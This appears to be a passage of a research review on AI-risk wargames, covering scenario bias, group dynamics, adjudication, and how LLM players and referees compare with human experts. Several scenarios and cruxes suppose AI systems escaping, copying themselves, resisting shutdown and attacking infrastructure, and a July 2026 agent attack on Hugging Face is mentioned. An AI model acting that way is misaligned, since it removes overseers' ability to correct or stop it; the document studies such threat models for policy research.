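Facts the organisers write into a scenario can hide disputes. A Robot Insurgency player who thinks AI agents could never attack on their own can object to the scenario or go along with it. If they go along with it for an hour, they will look in the notes as if they agree.

Weuve and colleagues list several faults of this type. A scenario may offer fewer options than the players would really have, or describe something so specifically that players fixate on it. They accept limits that the game's purpose requires, since a game about military options may have to rule out diplomacy. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, find the problem especially bad in games about cyber operations. If a scenario treats cyberspace as a place for warfare, players may neglect crime and propaganda. The technology also changes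 quickly. Between the 2017 and 2019 runs of a Naval War College game on critical infrastructure, the financial sector moved rapidly to cloud computing, so a dispute about banks' defences in the first run could have been out of date by the second.

The working group recommends testing how much a game's results depend on questionable assumptions. For an exercise about AI, organisers could prepare two briefings that differ in one fact, such as whether the system can run on ordinary computers, and give each to half the groups. They could also ask players to write down which statement in the briefing they find hardest to believe. This takes five minutes and would reveal some of the disputes that the scenario suppressed.

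A facilitator can introduce an assumption just by asking a question. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students the same films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, but varied the verb in the question. The average answer was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed" and 31.8 when it was "contacted."

Those students were guessing at something they had glimpsed, and an engineer with firm views about AI may be harder to sway. Still, a facilitator who asks "How will the system resist?" steers players toward arguing about methods of resistance. Asking "What will the system do next?" lets someone answer that it will keep balancing the grid. Facilitators can write their main questions in advance and have a colleague check them for hidden assumptions. The notetaker should record each question along with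 the answer, so analysts can tell whether the players or the facilitator raised the subject.

### Why players may agree too easily

Players usually know different things, and discussion is bad at pooling what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985) showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each student knew all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each student. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose A.

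Probability is part of the explanation. Suppose the five players in the grid game all know the same three reasons to expect a shutdown to work. Each also knows one warning that nobody else has heard, so the group has three reasons in favour and five against. If every player has a 25% chance of mentioning anything they know, a shared reason has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.75⁵), because any of the five could raise it, while a warning has a 25% chance. On average, the group will hear 2.3 of the three shared reasons and 1.25 of the five warnings. The players may agree on a shutdown that all of them would have questioned if they had pooled what they knew.

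*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012), a later analysis of 65 studies, supports the finding. Groups whose members held different pieces of the answer were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the information. These experiments are artificial, since the researchers hid the right answer and most participants had no expertise to draw on, whereas real experts know they are there to contribute something the others lack.

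AI exercises share the basic condition, however. Kollars and Schechter describe knowledge of cyber operations as scattered among companies, government agencies and hackers, each with its own jargon and often reasons to keep secrets. Adjudicators may know only one part of the field. A security engineer and a diplomat could therefore agree about "containment" while meaning different things by it. Before anyone recommends anything, the facilitator can ask each player in turn for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.

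Rank makes this worse. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, describes a retired three-star officer who led a team of players and redesigned the game during play. The game's director lacked the skill and courage to refuse, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored the game. A player with enough authority to rewrite the game can also end an argument by giving an opinion. Weuve and colleagues add that players often change their behaviour when officials from their own service or agency are watching, or when they know who will read the report.

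*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes experiments by Önkal and colleagues in which people gave more weight to forecasts from advisers with a good track record. High status alone did not increase an adviser's influence, but low status reduced it. Players in a cabinet exercise may therefore be more likely to ignore the junior analyst who understands the system than to believe the most senior person because of rank. Rank could matter more in a real ministry, where the senior person also controls careers. Anonymous written answers help with both problems, provided the facilitator reads them out before the senior players speak.

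Group polarisation is another source of false agreement. People who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction when they talk to each other, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want the group's approval. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) observed this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. They assembled ten groups of about six people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder groups had become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups had become more alike.

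When a ministry runs an exercise only for its own staff, disagreements that the players arrived with could therefore disappear during play, and two ministries that played separately could seem further apart than they were. Organisers can detect this by collecting players' private estimates before and after the exercise, though mixing staff from both ministries in the same exercise would be better still.

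### How memory and reporting change the record

After the system in the grid game escapes, the defence minister may sincerely remember having expected it. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and after the trips asked them to recall those estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had.

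Hindsight can erase a dispute during a debriefing. If two players disagreed about whether the system would move and it did, both may say they saw it coming. Having players write down their estimates before the second briefing prevents this, and also protects a player who was right from colleagues who claim to have agreed.

The organisers then decide what goes in the report. The working group's list of common failings includes reports that present something as the players' finding when it did not come from their interaction. For instance, an organiser who believes off switches don't work might write that "players recognised the limits of off switches" when one player had only mentioned the subject in passing. Weuve and colleagues warn of sponsors who reject inconvenient conclusions, and of a "quick look" summary that becomes the only analysis anyone does.

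None of this requires dishonesty. But the working group points out that wargaming has three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects others to reproduce the result exactly. It recommends independent reviewers who can reject assumptions, and outside analysts who watch the game.

The group also recommends making a game's design and play as consistent as possible with what the sponsor already thinks, to help the sponsor accept the results, though without letting those preconceptions drive the objectives or the analysis. That may be sensible when a navy wants to improve a plan, but if a government wants to know whether its beliefs about AI are sound, a design that agrees with those beliefs removes the disputes it most needs to hear.

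Sponsors' staff can also misjudge what the sponsor wants. Downes-Martin once heard an officer's staff explain their boss's main objective for a game, and refused to continue until he had met the boss, who flatly contradicted them. A game built on the staff's version would have produced answers and disputes about the wrong question.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

In games with rulings, all these influences come together in one person, the adjudicator. Downes-Martin calls adjudicators dominant players because, in Epstein's summary, whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. If the adjudicator thinks AI systems resist shutdown, the players will spend the next turn arguing about how to catch a system that resists. Downes-Martin proposes treating adjudicators as players and analysing their behaviour in the same way.

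Epstein's experiment with AI judges gives some idea of how much the adjudicator's freedom matters. He had each judge rule a second time on the same actions. The second ruling changed 3 to 6% of the results when a judge could only adjust odds from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the odds itself. This measures how consistent two particular AI models were. It doesn't show whether either set of rulings was right, or how consistent a human adjudicator would be.

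A case from Robert Rubel's essay, which Weuve and colleagues print as an appendix, shows why a complaint about a ruling deserves investigation. In a game between students from several war colleges, the players who commanded aircraft kept objecting to the results that a computer model gave them. After a long search, the organisers found that the model made American tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night, a rule written before pilots had night-vision goggles and infrared imaging. The players had sounded like bad losers, but they were right about the aircraft, and nobody had known that the model contained the outdated assumption.

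In the other game, commanders stopped trusting the shared electronic map. Nobody had told them that one symbol sometimes stood for several enemy units, and units they had destroyed stayed on the screen because the umpires couldn't keep up. An analyst might have mistaken their distrust of this map for distrust of shared maps in general.

The two complaints would have looked much the same in the notes. In an AI game, a player who says "it couldn't have copied itself that fast" might likewise have found a mistake in the rules or misunderstood the briefing. The organisers can only tell which if the adjudicator wrote down how fast the AI was assumed to copy itself.

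### Does a game have to predict anything?

A designer could reply that most of these problems matter only to people who want a forecast. If the purpose is to uncover assumptions, it doesn't matter that AI agents may never take over factories, or that the ending depended on a die roll. Weuve and colleagues take a similar position. They compare good analysis of a wargame to history rather than science, and say it should produce "issues raised, not lessons learned".

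Even an improbable scenario can expose players' assumptions. A player who says that engineers could never find every copy of an AI has revealed a belief about searches, copies and hardware that can be tested whether or not the attack in the scenario ever happens. A biased sample of players need not ruin an exercise either, since an assumption can be worth checking even if only one person holds it.

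But a game does have to predict which assumptions players would rely on outside it. If the science adviser expects the system to resist only because the briefing hinted that it would, the organisers have uncovered their own assumption. They could check by asking players the same question a month later, when the story is less fresh in their minds. The reply also can't show that an exercise has uncovered the most important assumptions, because a scenario without an open-weight model will produce few arguments about open-weight models.

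Rubel makes a more basic objection in his essay, that an event in which people only talk is not a wargame because nothing happens in it that could demonstrate anything. He calls such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". A Day After exercise is a BOGSAT by that standard, since no player's action changes what follows. That would be a serious fault in a test of a war plan, but when the aim is to learn what players assume, their words are the evidence, and the organisers have to work out the assumptions behind them. Weuve and colleagues doubt that talk alone can do this, because it produces plenty of opinion without any rigorous attempt to examine the reasons for it. Whether their criticism applies to a Day After exercise therefore depends mostly on the questions, the notes and the debriefing.

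### The same disagreement without a game

Studying people who disagree about AI without roles, rulings or an invented crisis can help show what the game contributes. The most careful such study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

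"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" describes a project whose 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. A player in a Day After exercise spends two. Both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

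| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither group moved far, and many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to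 close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. More cruxes might not help much, since their answers may be related and nobody knows how closely.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Much of the remaining difference was about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

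This study also has selection problems, so it can't show how common either view is. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says the institute identified cruxes better than similar projects did, but criticises such studies for not giving readers a complete argument or model of the world behind the numbers. A well-run debriefing might supply some of that.

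Related work is consistent with this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on the 2022 tournament that led to the collaboration. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better cruxes, which produced 75 forecasting questions.

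A September 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that both groups' short-term forecasts had greatly underestimated AI progress, according to an online guide, You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. That is a reason to trust their timelines less, but it may do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, because progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either side in the later collaboration. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to the real demonstrations that the sceptics said would change their views, and asking the same 11 people for their estimates again would be useful.

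### Which disputes appear in both places?

Several arguments from the games also divided the institute's participants, who had no roles to defend and no facilitator's story to follow.

| Dispute | In AI exercises | In the adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| How much time remains | Advice in Two Moonshots depended on it | The groups' dates were 405 years apart |
| What AI will want | Robot Insurgency players had to judge a silent AI's goals | The groups differed on how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction |
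| Whether people can respond in time | Players doubted that a wide shutdown would work | The groups differed on how well society will respond |
| Who launched an attack | Central to the first turn of Robot Insurgency | Not among the main findings |
| What to tell the public, and which institution should act | Came up in several exercises | Not among the main findings |
| Whether long theoretical arguments are a good guide | Not reported | A major difference between the groups |

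The first three are the least likely to be products of a game, though time needs a qualification. Unlike the organisers of Two Moonshots, the institute defined powerful AI for everyone, as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. With that definition, the two groups' estimates for 2100 were only two points apart. Some of the players' arguments about when AGI will arrive might also disappear if the briefing defined it. The dispute about how soon after that AI would replace people as the main force in the world would probably remain.

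Arguments about attribution and public messages seem to need a game. Players argue over who attacked Los Angeles only because the scenario includes an attack, and a forecaster has no public to reassure. These disputes are still evidence about what officials would have to settle in a crisis, but they may contain few assumptions about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI-risk arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, offers a way to check. It sorts each side's case into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An analyst could sort the players' reasons the same way and count how many of the causal ones mention AI.

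The last row may be the games' largest omission. A sceptic who thinks the world changes slowly can't argue that effectively in a scenario where AI agents have already seized factories, because the organisers have decided that this time it changed quickly. Two players may then spend two hours arguing about robots when they really disagree about whether such a scenario should influence policy at all. The facilitator can check for this before the briefing by asking each player how likely they think a crisis like this is in the next ten years.

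## Can AI players and referees stand in for people who disagree?

RAND's researchers needed four sessions over two months to hear 50 people respond to the Robot Insurgency scenario. AI players work much faster. For *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland, with language models playing all six roles.

Games between people are expensive and hard to analyse in bulk, as Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 works on AI in wargames. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months with people. Organisers can also change only one fact in the briefing between runs. When Adl and Williams told eight models that the United States might really coerce Denmark, all of them became more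 escalatory.

But extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves. Suppose a model recommends shutting down the grid system in 90% of runs, while real officials would do so 60% of the time. After 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 88% to 92%, still far from 60%. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times on a scale that always reads heavy.

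AI players can stand in for people in a study of disputes only if they raise the objections that officials would raise, and for similar reasons. Matching the officials' decisions isn't enough, since players can give the same advice for different reasons.

### How simulated teams compared with experts in 2024

The most detailed comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. In it, 214 national security experts played a crisis game in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president about a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats.

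In the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The teams then had to respond to China, which wanted to escalate in some games and preserve the status quo in others.

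The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. One model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six, whose backgrounds came from the human sample.

The simulated teams' choices were broadly similar to the experts'. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some differences were important. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

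The discussions were much less like those of real teams. Simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed, and seldom responded to the previous speaker except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it continued even when they stressed that players had to reach agreement through discussion. They also tried describing all the players on a team as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in their choices, so these simulations could hardly show how a clash of values affects advice.

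Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but they also led all three models to choose more actions than the experts did. The simulated players hardly argued, so an analyst couldn't explain these changes by identifying which argument won.

The players may have agreed partly because one model wrote all six parts. No player knew anything that the others didn't, and nobody needed persuading. Lamparth and colleagues left open whether models playing individual people would do better, and expected more capable models to produce less farcical discussions.

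### What newer models have changed

Newer models can oppose one another. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played rival leaders in nuclear crises. They produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such rival roles, yet some of them still objected to what others proposed. AI players therefore don't have to be as agreeable as they were in 2024. But Payne's games had no human players, so we can't tell from them whether AI players disagree about the same things as people.

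*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students in four crisis simulations. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

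The drop in agreement may exaggerate how far the models moved away from the students. Agreement was highest in a wildfire simulation that had only one round, so it is missing from the second-round figures. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt has the model make both rounds' choices in a single answer.

All six models justified their choices in similar ways. About a third of their explanations were mainly about stability and avoiding escalation, and few were openly adversarial. Solopova and colleagues did not analyse the students' reasons, so their study can't show whether the models and students gave similar reasons.

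Models have become better at playing different characters. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which people play wargames with AI assistants. In an early test with a small model, assistants meant to suit each participant behaved much alike. In an April 2025 game with the larger GPT-4o, ready-made characters such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor" gave distinctly different advice.

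However, a model told to be aggressive will argue for force without showing why a particular general would. Imitating real individuals is harder. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models experts' writing, including their PhD dissertations, and had the models label texts as each expert would. The labels varied little from one imitated expert to another. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in labelling, likewise concludes that models understate how much people disagree.

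A disagreement between AI players can also come from their instructions. League and Dawson ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which the models kept finding ways to avoid war. Giving one side more nuclear weapons didn't change that, but telling it to settle a border dispute on its own terms led to nuclear attacks. They ran each version only a few times, so the effect of the instructions is a hypothesis to test. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the models were following the historical record. Models discussing a rogue AI might similarly repeat well-known published arguments, which would reveal little about what ministers would assume.

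Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, conclude that games played entirely by language models provide data about the models, not about people. That is the safest reading of the evidence so far. AI developers have released stronger models since these comparisons, but none of the comparisons shows that simulated players raise the disputes human players would.

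### What happens when AI referees rule again

AI might be better suited to refereeing than to playing, because a referee doesn't have to imitate anyone. Epstein tested this by having different referees rule on the same 378 scripted actions from exercise 006, his game about the Hugging Face attack.

In the original rules, a player's stated odds of success set a target for a 20-sided die. A 60% chance gives a target of 9, and each drop of 5 percentage points raises the target by 1. The adjudicator then adds a bonus or penalty to the roll, based mainly on the number of arguments for and against the action. In one case, a roll of 10 plus a bonus of 2 gave 12, and the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on the same action without the rulebook, it set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll failed.

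Epstein compared the rulebook with single AI judges that could adjust the rulebook's target, single judges that set their own target, and a panel of four judges from different developers. The single judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5. The panel combined these two with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 and used the median of the four judges' odds.

| Adjudicator | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's (of 378) | Net change in successes | Outcomes the same judge changed when it ruled again |
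|---|---|---|---|
| One judge adjusting the rulebook | 18 to 20 | −13 to +8 | 3–6% |
| One judge ruling freely | 38 to 47 | −20 to +16 | 14–16% |
| Panel of four | 40 | +8 | Not tested |

The panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The success rate rose only from 72% to 74%, so an organiser who checked just that figure would have missed most of the changes.

When Opus and Gemini ruled freely as judges, they disagreed on 17.5% of outcomes. Two runs of the same model disagreed almost as often, on 14.7% of outcomes when averaged across the two models. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore have come from each model's own inconsistency rather than from a difference in how the two models judge a case. Nine games were too few to confirm the remaining gap of about 3 points.

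### Why the judges' spread was uninformative

Epstein had predicted that the panel's rulings would change more outcomes when its members gave very different odds. They didn't:

| Gap between the highest and lowest odds | Rulings | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 44 | 9.1% |
| 15 to 35 points | 248 | 10.9% |
| Over 35 points | 86 | 10.5% |

The gap had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the outcome changed. The judges could also say they were unsure, an option Epstein borrowed from Mouat's voting methods, but none did in 1,511 rulings. A confidence score below 0.4 would have counted as unsure, and the lowest was 0.56. An organiser therefore couldn't have used the gap or the judges' stated confidence to find the rulings most likely to change under another adjudicator.

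The changes in the table show only where the panel's outcomes differed from the rulebook's. Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so he couldn't tell whether a divided panel was more likely to reverse itself. Many disagreements also don't show up in the outcomes because they matter only on certain dice rolls. If the rulebook requires a 9 and the panel a 12, the outcome changes only on a roll of 9, 10 or 11, which happens 15% of the time. The narrowest group had only four changed outcomes, too few to rule out a real difference.

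Even measuring the spread takes care, because judges can set different targets for an action and still give it the same chance of success. On one action, the targets ranged from 11 to 17, but the judge who set 17 also gave a much larger bonus. The judges with the lowest and highest targets had both in effect given the action a 65% chance. Organisers should compare the odds that judges give rather than their targets or bonuses alone.

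### Would disagreement between people tell us more?

We can't tell this from Epstein's study, because no people ruled on the actions. One reason to expect a difference is that his AI judges all received the same prompt, while officials bring different knowledge to a game. In the earlier card example, the gap between the defence minister and the science adviser was useful because their explanations revealed opposite assumptions about whether the system would move. Epstein's judges also gave reasons, but he tested whether the size of their spread predicted whether outcomes changed, not whether their reasons revealed different assumptions.

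Research on labelling texts gives some reason for optimism about AI judges. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models mostly disagreed with people on texts that people also disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement between models and a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports that three models from different companies were less accurate on passages where they disagreed. But labelling a text is very different from judging whether an invented AI could escape, and the researchers had human labels to compare the models with.

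Organisers of a matrix game could make a similar comparison by having a model predict how the players will vote and then comparing the prediction with their actual votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why they should check both how divided the model expects the players to be and which view it expects most of them to hold. Suppose 20% of officials think engineers can find every copy of the grid system, but the model predicts 80%. The variance, p × (1 − p), is 0.16 in both cases, so the model would be right about how divided the officials are but wrong about what most of them believe.

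Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. This would give a first comparison with human rulings, though two people can't show much about how widely such rulings vary. For now, his results come from one exercise with no correct answers. He also tested his own consultancy's software, and the consultancy could benefit commercially if more people used these methods.

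### Using AI players to start human arguments

AI players may be more useful for provoking disagreement among human players than for replacing those players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which an AI played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations and staged media footage. Some participants wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

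The participants were real officials, so their disagreement was evidence about human assumptions even though an AI had provoked it. A person playing Russia might have provoked the same split, but there was no such game for comparison. The AI was less useful for understanding Russian thinking. Experts found it more rational than the Kremlin, and it often failed to explain why it chose one action over another. The game used an older ChatGPT model, and Wolfe attributes both problems partly to the instructions.

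AI can also help organisers prepare and analyse games. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using AI games to generate hypotheses, not to replace research on people. Panda and Reddie suggest having models search notes and transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. People would then have to interpret the results.

Before the grid game, for example, organisers could run 50 games with AI players and list every objection raised to a shutdown. During the debriefing, they could ask the human players about any objections on the list that nobody had raised in their own game. They should withhold the list until everyone has written down their own reasons, since players who have seen it may repeat an objection they wouldn't have thought of themselves.
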